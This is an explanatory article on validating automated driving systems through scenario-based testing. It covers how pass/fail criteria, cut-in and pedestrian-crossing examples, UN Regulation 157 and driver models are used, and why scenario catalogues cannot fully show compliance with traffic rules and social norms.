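# Validating automated driving against traffic rules and social norms: what scenario-based testing can and cannot show

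## What scenario-based testing is and what an automated vehicle must comply with

Scenario-based testing checks how an automated vehicle drives. Engineers choose a set of traffic situations, run the vehicle or its software through each one, and compare the recorded behaviour with criteria they fixed beforehand. The method applies to automated driving systems (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver, at least under stated conditions. These systems are Levels 3 to 5 on the scale of the engineering society SAE, which starts at Level 0. Their manufacturers have to show that the car behaves acceptably toward everyone else on the road, whereas below Level 3 a person remains responsible for the driving and the manufacturer mainly has to show that the assistance functions work safely with that person.

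To behave acceptably, an automated car must stay within the physical limits its designers set, obey traffic law, and deal with pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers in ways they can understand. Scenario tests work well for checking physical limits but much less well for checking how the car treats other people.

### From test kilometres to scenarios

Manufacturers of driver assistance systems could show safety by driving long distances and counting the problems. For a system that replaces the driver, the distances become impractically long because fatal accidents are rare. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, estimates that such testing would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. Existing test fleets would need decades, in some cases centuries, to drive that far.

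Steininger (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, a conference talk for the testing company TÜV SÜD, puts the rate of fatal accidents on motorways at one per 614 million kilometres. He calculates that showing with 95% confidence that a system halves this risk would take 6.14 billion test kilometres. Human drivers would have about ten fatal accidents over that distance and a system twice as safe about five, so even then the comparison would depend on a small number of accidents. The German engineers Wachenfeld and Winner called this problem an "approval trap", a phrase that Steimle, Menzel and Maurer take up in *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021).

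Engineers can collect difficult situations, describe them and stage them on purpose instead of waiting for them to turn up. The German project PEGASUS developed this idea into a method between January 2016 and June 2019, with a budget of €34.5 million and 17 partners, including Audi, BMW, Volkswagen, Bosch and TÜV SÜD. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) coordinated the work. According to DLR's project page, *PEGASUS*, existing tests either took too much time and money or left gaps, and each manufacturer had its own procedures. PEGASUS was meant to replace these with one approach and the same criteria for every vehicle.

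*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which borrows from scenario-based testing for use with farm machinery, divides the method into five steps. Engineers derive scenarios from traffic data and expert knowledge, set requirements and criteria for judging whether they are met, and store the scenarios and criteria in a common database. They then run the tests and compare the evidence with safety claims made in advance. This comparison contributes to a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in its intended use.

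The partners tried this approach on a "highway chauffeur", a Level 3 system that drives at up to 130 km/h, follows traffic through jams, changes lanes and brakes in emergencies. Construction sites, slip roads and extreme weather were out of scope, as were pedestrians, because the system was designed for motorways. Two successor projects, SET Level and VV-Methods, extended the work to towns, according to Galbas (2020), the coordinator of VV-Methods. In towns, it is hard to avoid the question of how a car should treat pedestrians.

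PEGASUS did not solve the statistical problem. Steininger concluded that nobody can give valid statistical proof that a system meets the safety target before it goes on sale, so it has to be observed in the field afterwards.

### From a described situation to a test case

The vocabulary comes largely from the same circle of German projects. A scene is a snapshot of the road and everything and everyone on it. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, with the actors, their actions and the surroundings. Steimle and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail:

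- A functional scenario describes the situation in words.
- A logical scenario gives a range for each parameter, sometimes with a probability distribution over the range.
- A concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter.

Some engineers add a level, the abstract scenario, between the functional and the logical one. It describes the relations between road users in machine-readable form. Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026) generate finished simulations from such descriptions in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*.

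Steininger illustrated the three levels with a car that comes up behind a slow traffic jam in a motorway curve. In the logical scenario, the car's speed ranges from 80 to 130 km/h and the jam's from 0 to 30 km/h. In the concrete scenario, the car drives at 100 km/h and the jam moves at 30 km/h. The same three levels can describe a pedestrian crossing in a town. The values below are illustrative.

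| | Functional | Logical | Concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Town street with a marked pedestrian crossing | Lane width 2.75–3.75 m | 3.25 m |
| Car | Approaches the crossing | Speed 20–50 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Gap between car and crossing at the start | Car still some way off | 10–80 m | 45 m |
| Pedestrian | Walks up to the kerb in order to cross | 0–5 m from the kerb, walking at 0.5–2 m/s | 2 m from the kerb, walking at 1.4 m/s |
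| Weather | Rain | 0.1–10 mm of rain per hour | 2 mm per hour |

In the concrete scenario, the pedestrian reaches the kerb after about a second and a half. The car would reach the crossing after four seconds if it did not slow down, and it can stop comfortably before then with a steady deceleration of about 1.4 m/s². With other values from the same logical scenario, such as 50 km/h and 10 metres, the car would have to brake at almost 10 m/s², which is more than tyres can deliver on a wet road. One functional scenario therefore contains both easy and impossible cases, and someone has to decide which to run.

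A concrete scenario does not define what counts as passing. Engineers still disagree about whether it should, and Steimle and colleagues firmly argue that it should not. In their view, the scenario describes what happens, and a test case consists of a concrete scenario plus one or more criteria. A pass/fail criterion is the condition on the recorded behaviour that decides whether the vehicle passed. It needs a metric (a formula that turns the recording into a number), a threshold, and often a period during which it applies. For example, a criterion for automatic braking makes sense only while the system is switched on.

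All of this applies within the system's operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it was designed for. If the ODD covers town streets with a 50 km/h limit in daylight and rain, the crossing belongs in the test programme. Snow is outside that ODD, so the programme leaves out the crossing in snow, but the car must then have some way to avoid driving there when it snows.

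Tests run in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. Most run in simulation because exhaustive testing on real roads is, as Bartocci and colleagues put it, costly, impractical and dangerous. In the PEGASUS scheme, a program automatically varied the parameters of the logical scenarios and searched for the worst cases. Engineers ran a selection of these on a closed track, with remotely guided vehicles and a soft dummy car that the test vehicle could hit without much damage, and used the results to check the simulation. On public roads, they could choose the route, the weather and the time of day, but not what other people did. Those drives supplied data for the scenario database, along with what Steininger calls "surprises" in a diagram.

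### Limits, rules and interactions

Suppose the car in the concrete scenario stops before the crossing. Whether it behaved as it should depends on what one requires of it.

A technical limit is a numerical bound on a measurable quantity of the vehicle's motion. For example, acceleration might have to stay below 4 m/s² in either direction. A sensor records the value, and anyone can compare it with the bound.

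A traffic rule is a legal provision on how road users must behave. For example, section 26 of the German Road Traffic Regulation (StVO) requires drivers to let pedestrians cross at a marked crossing if the pedestrians recognisably want to use it. Drivers may approach only at moderate speed and must wait if necessary. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) notes that in the European Union, the approval of a vehicle type depends on compliance with local traffic rules, which differ between member states. Some researchers translate such rules into formal logic so that a program can check a drive against them. But "recognisably" and "moderate" are open terms, which take judgement to apply in each case, and section 26 puts no number on either.

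An interaction requirement concerns an encounter in which each party's behaviour depends on what the other does or seems about to do. At the crossing, the car might be required to make its intention to yield clear without intimidating or confusing the pedestrian. This requirement reflects a social norm, an expectation about behaviour that road users share, whether or not the law states it. Such expectations can conflict. In an example from Salem and colleagues, passengers want the car to stop for pedestrians only when a collision is imminent, while pedestrians want it to slow down early, out of respect for their right of way.

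A single run can comply with the speed limit and the duty to give way and still be a bad encounter for the pedestrian. If the car holds 40 km/h until it is 16 metres from the crossing and then brakes at just under 4 m/s², it stops before the markings, within the limit, and the pedestrian can cross. But before the car brakes, the pedestrian has stood at the kerb for more than a second watching it approach without slowing. Many people would step back. A lawyer might add that 40 km/h was not a "moderate" approach, which shows how easily a question about a traffic rule becomes one about interaction. The recording contains the car's speed and braking, but not how the pedestrian interpreted them.

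### Norm behaviour and target behaviour

Salem and several colleagues, mostly at the Technical University of Braunschweig, have proposed two terms to distinguish a general expectation from an instruction that an engineer can implement. They introduced the terms in German, as *Normverhalten* and *Sollverhalten*, in *Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge* (Salem, Haber and colleagues, 2022), and refined them in the 2024 paper.

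Norm behaviour is the behaviour required to meet legal, social and ethical needs across scenarios. It may contain conflicts and is not yet tied to particular circumstances. Target behaviour is what a road user should do in one specific scenario, once the norms have been interpreted and the conflicts between them settled. At the crossing, "respect the pedestrian's right of way" is norm behaviour, while "keep the lane and stop before the markings" is target behaviour for a car when its position and the pedestrian's are specified.

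Moving from one to the other requires decisions as well as added detail. The 2022 paper gives the example of a solid line on a road, where the norm is that drivers do not cross it. If an obstacle blocks the car's own lane and the neighbouring lane is free, the developers may decide that the car should cross the line, and may appeal to the provision on necessity in German law on regulatory offences. A court or an ethics council may establish only afterwards whether that was legitimate. The developers therefore need a record of what they assumed and why, which is the main thing the paper's method is meant to provide.

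Engineers attach pass/fail criteria to concrete scenarios, so they can check only target behaviour. Steimle and colleagues also allow criteria that span a whole set of scenarios, for example to support a statistical argument. These criteria help with averages, but the set is still a finite list that somebody chose, and each entry still rests on an interpretation of the norm. The norm also applies to all the situations that nobody listed.

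### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether that specification is the right one. A test programme can fully verify a system without validating its specification, as the pedestrian crossing example shows.

Salem and colleagues turned Section 26 into a small set of formal rules and applied them to two scenarios, using a logic program instead of a vehicle. Roughly, the rules were that there is a valid crossing if the markings and the sign are present and the car is near them, that a pedestrian near a valid crossing intends to cross, and that the car stops if the pedestrian intends to cross. The program detected no contradiction among the rules.

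In scenario A, the pedestrian walks straight onto the crossing, and the program requires the car to stop, as the law is meant to ensure. In scenario B, the pedestrian crosses the road a little earlier, between the approaching car and the markings. Because this pedestrian does not count as "near the crossing", the program assigns them no intention to cross and lets the car continue at its desired speed, and it hits them. A vehicle that followed these rules perfectly would have passed every test of conformity with them. The mistake was to assume that a person's position shows what they intend to do.

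To repair this, the authors removed the condition on the pedestrian's exact position, a change for which they found some support in German court decisions. The car now stops in both scenarios, but it also stops for anyone who happens to be standing on the pavement close to a crossing. The authors suggest that a further version would have to take account of the pedestrian's posture. The 2022 paper had already varied the situation by adding a parked car that hid the approach to the crossing, and there too the legal analysis for the open view could not be applied unchanged.

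The exercise covers only two scenarios and one paragraph of law, which the authors acknowledge is a small basis. It does show that a consistent specification can be a bad one, and that varying the scenario can expose the fault. But this method misses faults in situations that nobody thought to include, and the authors say that a proof of a sufficiently valid scenario catalogue "is yet to be given". They also hold that experts have to judge whether target behaviour meets the needs behind it, because formal language can capture those needs only in part.

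Technical limits need validation too, since someone must justify 4 m/s² rather than 3. But engineers can directly measure the quantity that a technical limit restricts, whereas for an interaction requirement they have to choose a proxy. For instance, they could require the car to begin braking at least three seconds before it would reach the crossing. The late-braking car described above would fail, because it waited until about a second and a half before, and a revised version could pass in every scenario on the list. Pedestrians might still think the revised car is slowing down to park rather than yielding to them, and these tests would not show whether they do.

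## How to test a technical limit with scenarios

Engineers can check a limit on acceleration without guessing what a pedestrian is thinking, but the test still takes several steps. They follow the same steps for harder requirements, such as avoiding a collision when another car cuts in.

### Maximum acceleration

Engineers begin by writing the limit as a condition on a recorded signal. If a(t) is the car's acceleration along the road at time t and a_max is the limit, the condition is:

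|a(t)| ≤ a_max at every moment t of the test

The vertical bars make the limit apply to braking as well as to speeding up. With a limit of 4 m/s², a single reading of 4.1 m/s² fails the run, so the sensor, the sampling rate and the amount of smoothing all affect the result. A pothole can cause a spike unrelated to how the car drives, while heavy smoothing can hide brief, hard braking.

The limit also needs exceptions, because a car that may never brake harder than 4 m/s² will sometimes hit something it could have avoided. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that steer, accelerate and brake within a motorway lane without the driver's input, treats a collision risk as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent the collision. Engineers could suspend a comfort limit in such cases.

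The next step is to choose a logical scenario in which the car is likely to approach the limit. Joining a motorway from a short slip road is more useful than cruising on an empty motorway, because the car has to gain speed quickly. For example, the car might enter the slip road at 40 km/h, have between 100 and 300 metres to accelerate, and need to join traffic moving at 80 to 120 km/h. Gradient and load could also vary within the ranges that the ODD allows. With these illustrative values, reaching 120 km/h within 100 metres would take about 4.9 m/s², so to stay within the limit the car has to join more slowly or wait for another gap.

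The engineers then pick concrete cases across the ranges, including the extremes, run them, and note the highest acceleration in each. The margin is the limit minus that peak, so a peak of 3.4 m/s² leaves a margin of 0.6 m/s². Where the margin is small, they run more cases with similar values, because a violation is most likely there.

The test report should include the smallest margin and the parameter values that produced it. "Passed all 500 runs" could describe a car that never exceeded 2 m/s² or one that reached 3.95 m/s². If the accelerometer is accurate only to within 0.1 m/s², the second car has not clearly passed.

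### A car cuts in

In the next example, again with illustrative values, the tested car drives at 60 km/h. Another car moves into its lane 10 metres ahead and continues at a constant 40 km/h. The gap between them must never shrink to zero.

The speed difference v is 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s. If the tested car needs a reaction time τ of 0.75 seconds before it brakes, the gap d shrinks by vτ, about 4.2 metres, in the meantime. That leaves 5.8 metres in which to lose the speed difference. Losing it at a constant deceleration b takes a distance of v²/(2b), so the deceleration needed is:

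b = v² / (2(d − vτ)) ≈ 2.65 m/s²

The same equation gives the smallest gap at which the car can still avoid a collision. If it can brake at no more than 6 m/s²:

d_min = vτ + v² / (2 × 6 m/s²) ≈ 6.7 m

A slower car cutting in makes the task much harder:

| Speed of the other car | Speed difference | Braking needed from a 10 m gap | Smallest avoidable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 10 km/h | 0.5 m/s² | 2.7 m |
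| 40 km/h | 20 km/h | 2.65 m/s² | 6.7 m |
| 30 km/h | 30 km/h | 9.3 m/s² | 12.0 m |
| 20 km/h | 40 km/h | 37 m/s² | 18.6 m |

At a gap of 10 metres, the car can handle the cases in the top two rows but not the others. If every test used a gap above 20 metres, the car would pass them all at these speeds, and the results would show little about its limits.

Engineers can find the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Suppose the car passes at 20 metres and fails at 4. They try 12 metres (pass), 8 (pass), 6 (fail), 7 (pass), 6.5 (fail) and 6.75 (pass). After these six runs, they know the boundary lies between 6.5 and 6.75 metres. Testing every quarter of a metre from 4 to 20 would have taken 65 runs.

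The boundary of a real car will differ from the calculated one because the formula assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly. If deceleration instead builds up at 12.65 m/s³, a rate given in the United Nations regulation, the smallest avoidable gap rises from 6.7 to 8.0 metres. At 10 metres, the car then has 2 metres to spare rather than 3.3. The formula is useful for deciding where to test, but the reported margin should come from the test runs.

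### Why these results are conclusive

Someone who doubts the result of the cut-in test can repeat it. The gap is measurable, and nobody disputes the threshold of "no contact". The parameters are also bounded, because the ODD limits the tested car's speed and the other car cannot be closer than zero metres.

If an automated car avoids a collision when the gap to another car is 8 metres, it should also avoid one at 9 metres, so a few runs near the boundary between passing and failing can replace many others. This assumption about the software can fail. A car that brakes for some gaps and swerves for others might pass at 7 and 9 metres but hit the other car at 8. Engineers should therefore also run some cases well away from the boundary, where they expect an easy pass.

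Finally, the other car can follow a script. A real driver might notice the danger and speed up, but the test is meant to show whether the automated car can avoid a collision without such help. A test at a pedestrian crossing, however, needs simulated road users who respond, because each party waits to see what the other will do and a script would remove much of the interaction being tested.

### The number of test cases

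In the cut-in scenario, only one parameter varied at a time. Five parameters with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, which would take a single computer 69 days at one minute per run. A sixth parameter with ten values would extend that to almost two years, and a software update might mean running the whole programme again.

Most failures need only a few conditions to coincide, for example a low sun, a wet road and a white lorry. Engineers can therefore test fewer combinations by requiring that every combination of values for any three parameters appears in at least one run, which they call 3-wise coverage. For five parameters with ten values each, this takes at least 1,000 runs instead of 100,000. In failure records from other kinds of software, no failure needed more than six conditions at once. Nobody has comparable records for automated driving, so engineers have to guess how many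 parameters to combine.

Functional decomposition reduces the work further. Engineers divide the driving function into layers that detect objects, classify them, predict their movements, plan a manoeuvre and carry it out, and they test each layer separately. The sun's position affects the cameras but not the brakes, so engineers can leave it out of the brake tests. They can also use one set of perception tests for similar scenarios.

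The savings are large, though what remains is still a lot. For a Level 3 motorway system and nine logical scenarios, including cut-ins and the end of a traffic jam, an estimate with assumed parameters and step sizes runs as follows:

| Coverage | Runs with the complete system | Runs after decomposition | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-wise (best case) | 6.8 million | 50,000 | about 130-fold |
| 10-wise (worst case) | 670 trillion | 31 trillion | about 20-fold |

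Part of the reduction also depends on the assumption that a simpler layer needs less coverage than the whole system. No one has proved that testing the layers separately can fully replace testing the complete car. For example, a slightly late detection and a slightly optimistic prediction might each be acceptable alone but cause a collision together.

Engineers can also let earlier results determine the next run. The halving procedure does this for one parameter, and Bayesian optimisation does it for several. In Bayesian optimisation, a program first runs a small sample of cases and fits a statistical model to the results. For every untested combination, the model gives a predicted result and an uncertainty. A selection rule then picks a case where the predicted result is poor or the uncertainty is high. After each run, the program updates the model and chooses again.

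Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, used Bayesian optimisation to search for failures in software that plans a car's path on a straight two-lane highway. They varied the car's speed, the speed of a vehicle ahead and the initial distance between them. To know in advance where the failures were, they first ran all 1,331 combinations on a grid of 11 values per parameter. In 108 of these runs, the car left the road or the software could not find a valid path, and the two kinds of failure occupied separate regions of the grid. The optimiser started with 15 runs and typically needed fewer than 100 in total to find a failure of each kind.

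The selection rule mattered a great deal. A greedy rule, which favoured cases likely to beat the worst result so far, failed to find both regions in five of ten searches when it measured failure by how far the car strayed sideways, because it kept testing near the first failure it found. A rule with more randomness did better. With six parameters, including wind and road friction, the full grid took 19,800 runs. The optimiser again used far fewer, although one search needed 472 runs to find the rarer kind of failure. Alternating between two measures of failure made the search more reliable.

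These savings are somewhat overstated, because Awasthi and colleagues stopped each search once it had found every kind of failure known from the grid. Engineers testing a new system have no list of known failures, so they cannot tell whether a search has stopped too early. Bayesian optimisation is good at showing that a car fails somewhere, but a search that finds no failures is weaker evidence that the car never fails.

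To turn even a complete map of passes and failures into an accident rate, engineers also need to know how often each situation occurs. If a dangerous cut-in happened once every 10,000 kilometres and the car collided in one out of every 1,000 cut-ins, it would have one such collision every 10 million kilometres. Scenario tests can help estimate how often a cut-in leads to a collision, but the frequency of cut-ins has to come from real traffic. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) assessed ten ways to reduce road testing, including several kinds of decomposition and scenario-based testing, and concluded that none could fully replace road testing.

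### The cut-in rule in UN Regulation No. 157

Approval authorities already use a version of the cut-in calculation under the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. The regulation applies to roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and oncoming traffic is physically separated. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h.

Under the regulation, the system has to avoid a collision with a slower car that cuts in at constant speed if two further conditions hold. The other car's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before its front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. At that point, the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed difference, must satisfy:

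time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

This is the formula for the smallest avoidable gap, divided by v, with a delay of 0.35 seconds instead of 0.75. For a speed difference of 20 km/h, the limit is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres, compared with 6.7 metres in the example. The limit is less strict than the smaller gap suggests, because the delay starts later. Including the 0.72 seconds of visible movement before the delay, the system has at least 1.07 seconds before it must be braking at full force.

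The pass/fail criteria come from technical requirements like this one, which are worded to apply to any combination of parameters within the system's ODD. The approval authority chooses the parameter values for the track tests, which makes it harder to tune a car to a known list. The tests must include difficult cut-ins and, where they exist, cases where a collision is unavoidable. In those cases, the manufacturer must show that the system does not deactivate or unreasonably switch strategy. Simulation can supplement the prescribed track and road tests but cannot replace them.

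The World Forum that maintains UN vehicle regulations has since adopted a supplement that mainly concerns lane changes by the automated vehicle itself (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2025). A later proposal would exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under the new general UN regulation for automated driving systems (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2026).

The United Nations regulation also offers two computer models of a "competent and careful" human driver to separate preventable collisions from unpreventable ones. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the automated system should avoid it too. In law, the "competent and careful" standard covers much more than braking in time. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements*, a paper on the models from the European Commission's research centre, covers motorway situations in which a car cuts in, a car ahead brakes suddenly,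 or a car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle.

Both simulated drivers respond only by braking, but they decide differently when to brake. The fixed-delay driver ignores the other car until that car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. Deceleration rises to about 7.6 m/s² within 0.6 seconds.

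The anticipating driver predicts from the speeds of both cars whether their paths will meet. Two scores between 0 and 1 determine how hard it brakes. The proactive score rises when the gap would be too small if the other car braked hard, and it produces braking of up to 4 m/s². The critical score rises when a collision is close even if the other car keeps its speed, and it increases the braking to up to 6 m/s². In the worked example, with a gap of 10 metres, the proactive score is 1 and the critical score is 0, so the driver brakes at 4 m/s². The critical score reaches 1 at 6.7 metres, the boundary calculated above, because the model uses the same delay and maximum braking.

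### Checking the simulated drivers against real ones

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) compares both models with drivers who narrowly avoided a collision. The data came from SHRP2, an American project that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in everyday driving. The researchers narrowed 685 recorded cut-ins to 38 near-crashes with usable video in which the driver braked and was not distracted.

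The researchers reconstructed the movements of both cars, removed the human driver's braking and let each model take over. The other car always repeated its original path. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

| | Fixed-delay driver | Anticipating driver |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which the model braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Typical timing compared with the human (median) | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
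| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The human drivers had avoided all three crashes in the table. In each, the other car moved sideways quickly, and the fixed-delay driver ignores sideways speed. The anticipating driver sometimes reacted too early. It braked more than two seconds before the human in five events, and in one it reacted to a car that was still two lanes away. According to Olleja and colleagues, an earlier comparison on ordinary motorway traffic, *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, also found that this model often braked for cars that never left their lane.

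Thirty-eight events are a small sample, and the selection could have favoured either good or bad drivers. Two thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was probably average or somewhat less safe than average. If so, the result counts more strongly against the fixed-delay driver, because a careful person should have reacted earlier than these drivers did.

Errors in the driver models can make an approval test too lenient or too strict. If the simulated driver reacts too late, some collisions that people can avoid are classed as "unpreventable", and a system could pass despite having them. A simulated driver that brakes at every small movement sets a standard that careful people do not meet, and a car built to match it might brake so often that it annoys its passengers and surprises the drivers behind.

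### Tests that are too easy

Some tests do not challenge the car at all. In *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues ran track tests designed for driver assistance on the Waymo Driver, a Level 4 system. The tests came from Euro NCAP, the European consumer safety programme, and NHTSA, the American road safety agency.

In one test, a child-sized dummy steps out from behind two parked cars. The Waymo Driver detected the dummy before it disappeared behind the cars, and slowed down early. It also slowed for the parked cars and for a junction further along the track, so the emergency the test was supposed to create never happened.

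The protocol did not specify the lane markings or the road beyond the test area in enough detail for a system that plans that far ahead. To make the situation an emergency again, the engineers deleted the junction from the car's digital map, covered the signs, and added more vehicles with objects underneath them to block the sensors' view. In another test, they needed a taller vehicle in front to keep the system from detecting a stationary car over the vehicle's roof. In the cut-in tests, they reduced the gap from the prescribed 10.7 and 7.5 metres to 6 and then 3 metres.

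The Waymo Driver avoided contact in every run, with and without the changes, so these runs did not find its limit. Going further was hard because the soft dummy car could not reliably brake harder than about 5 m/s². Editing the map for the test could also make the system look better than it is, even by accident.

All the authors worked for Waymo, which has an interest in arguing that simple track tests cannot be used to rank its product. But they also warn that a company could create false confidence in a Level 4 vehicle by claiming to have passed the unmodified tests, and this warning applies to Waymo too. An approval authority can guard against this by asking for the recorded speeds and distances, which show whether the car faced the emergency named in the test.

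## How to tell when a scenario test cannot settle a requirement

The cut-in test gave clear results because engineers could measure the gap, nobody disputed the threshold, and the other car could follow a script. Many requirements lack at least one of these advantages. Someone who has to validate a requirement, or judge a manufacturer's claim to have done so, can ask five questions about it:

1. Is there an agreed pass/fail criterion?
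2. Can the other road users follow a script without spoiling the test?
3. Can one encounter show compliance, or only a pattern over many?
4. Does the right answer stay the same across places and over time?
5. Can anyone show that the scenario catalogue covers the situations that matter?

Each "no" answer makes a wrong result more likely, either a false pass, where the car passes the test without meeting the requirement, or a false fail, where it meets the requirement but fails the test.

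### Is there an agreed criterion?

The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping contains an exact formula for cut-ins, but much of its other language is looser. For example, the vehicle must behave like a "good driver". *Automated driving* (2024), an article from the Dutch research organisation TNO, reports that such wording has left manufacturers and approval authorities unsure what to do. TNO's *Safe AV-human interaction* gives "responsible, predictable, and conflict-avoiding behaviour" as another example.

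An expert watching a test drive can directly judge a requirement that is not stated in numbers, but a program that evaluates thousands of simulated runs needs a numerical criterion. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) points out that engineers therefore have to translate the requirement into a metric and a threshold. They can ask people to label recorded situations as critical or harmless and fit the threshold to those labels, but the resulting number doesn't show whether the people disagreed.

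A scenario test can apply its threshold correctly and still give the wrong result for the requirement. Suppose an automated car must join a main road without inconveniencing the drivers already on it, and engineers test this by checking that nobody behind has to brake harder than 2 m/s². The car passes when it pulls out in front of a lorry whose driver brakes at 1.8 m/s² for several seconds and then spends a minute regaining speed, even though this inconveniences the driver. It fails when it merges into a slow queue where drivers are taking turns and the car behind briefly brakes at 2.2 m/s², even though that driver doesn't mind.

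### Can the other road users follow a script?

A scripted pedestrian can cause both false passes and false failures at a crossing. Suppose the pedestrian steps out after three seconds whatever the car does. A car that rolls right up to the markings before stopping will pass, because the pedestrian crosses unharmed. A real pedestrian might have stayed on the kerb, and the car might then have driven on. Another car slows early and gently, which would have been enough for most people to judge when to go, but it fails because the scripted pedestrian steps out at the worst moment and gets hit.

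Collision counts from simulations can therefore be misleading. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) collects figures on who caused the crashes that various test programs generated. In one program, the other vehicles started at random positions and drove at constant speed, and they were to blame for all 1,109 accidents. Another program, AV-Fuzzer, adapts the other vehicles' behaviour to the tested car, but a manual analysis still blamed them for 151 of its 192 accidents. According to Li and colleagues, designing simulated drivers who create difficult but manageable situations is as complex as designing a safe autopilot.

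One recommendation is to use short scenarios in which the tested car has to give way. The other vehicles are then entitled to keep going, so they can follow a script as long as they obey the traffic rules. This works well for a junction with a yield sign. It leaves out encounters in which people have to settle who goes first, such as two cars meeting in a street narrowed by parked vehicles, or a driver with priority waving someone through, because the script fixes the order in advance.

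### Can one encounter show compliance?

A single reading above an acceleration limit violates it, but a single long wait at a junction does not make a car an obstruction. German law forbids driving so slowly, without good reason, that it impedes the flow of traffic. Any careful driver sometimes waits ten seconds for a gap, but a car that waits that long at every junction, including empty ones, causes queues all over town.

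Suppose a car often waits when it has no need to. If engineers allow ten seconds per run, it passes every time. If they cut the limit to four seconds to catch the habit, they also fail a car that waited because a van was hiding a cyclist. The fault is how often the car waits needlessly, and a time limit on a single run cannot measure that.

Li and colleagues found such a habit in Apollo, an open-source autopilot. In 12.7% of its tests at a merge with a yield sign, it held back although it could have gone safely. A test that counted only collisions would have passed all of these runs. Whether 12.7% is too much again depends on the criteria. Working out how many encounters are needed to establish such a rate is a statistical problem that also arises in monitoring after release.

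Even with many runs, engineers have to decide how to combine the results. Neurohr and colleagues note that the share of runs passed may suffice for a comfort function but may be a poor measure for a safety goal. A 99% pass rate is good for smooth lane changes, but a car that collides in 1% of ordinary cut-ins is unfit for the road.

### Does the right answer stay the same?

In most of the United States, a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping. In New York City, this is illegal unless a sign permits it. The same recording can therefore pass in one city and fail in another, even if the junctions are identical.

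Engineers can account for differences in written law by making the jurisdiction part of the scenario, but this multiplies the work. Salem and colleagues limited their example to Germany for this reason, and even there they had to consider case law and legal literature as well as the traffic code. Social norms are harder to account for because nobody publishes an authoritative list for each city.

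The law also changes. Until 2020, the German traffic code required drivers to leave a "sufficient" distance when overtaking a cyclist. Since then it has required at least 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres elsewhere. An older test programme that used 1.3 metres as the "sufficient" distance would now pass cars that break the law.

People's habits change too, partly because of the automated cars themselves. In *Driver behavioural adaptations to simulated automated vehicles, potential implications for traffic microsimulation* (2023), changes in the surrounding traffic affected how people drove, including how fast they accelerated at traffic lights. The study attributes such effects to "social contagion", in which drivers pick up the behaviour of those around them, and recommends updating the models of human drivers used in traffic simulation. A model based on recordings from before automated cars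 were common may leave gaps in traffic that later drivers would not. Neurohr and colleagues also list new types of vehicle and new regulations among the changes, and conclude that a catalogue that is complete when engineers write it can be incomplete by the time the car goes on sale.

### Can anyone show that the catalogue is sufficient?

Experts who write scenarios can overlook combinations of conditions, and recordings contain only what happened where someone was recording. Random selection can also miss situations. Li and colleagues point out that the ten maps built into the driving simulator Carla contain only two roundabouts in total. A car that handles roundabouts badly could therefore pass a long programme of random routes.

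*Navigating Dimensionality through State Machines in Automotive System Validation* (2024) describes a comparison between this problem and the "coupon collector's problem" in probability theory. A collector buys packets that each contain one random card and wants to know how many packets it will take to complete the set. For n equally common cards, the average is:

n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

If there were 100 equally common types of scenario, engineers would need about 519 random encounters on average to see every type. In real traffic, some types are much rarer than others. If one type makes up one in a million encounters, seeing it once takes a million encounters on average. The calculation also assumes a known number of types, and nobody knows how many types of traffic situation there are.

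Suppose the engineers do test every scenario on their list. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that the remaining risk would still be unknown. They define the probability that the car fails in a randomly chosen scenario as:

pfs = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here x is a concrete scenario, I(x) is 1 if the car fails in it and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) describes how often the scenario occurs in real operation. Scenario tests supply I(x) for the listed scenarios, but Op(x), such as the frequency of cut-ins, has to come from real traffic.

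How often each type of encounter occurs also determines which faults matter most. Suppose a car fails in one out of ten encounters of a rare type, which makes up one in 100,000 of all encounters. It also fails in one out of 1,000 encounters of a common type, which makes up one in ten. In a million encounters, the rare type causes one failure and the common type causes 100. A search for difficult scenarios will probably find the rare fault first, but fixing it will remove only about 1% of the failures. Similarly, in a study of large IBM software systems, more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation on average.

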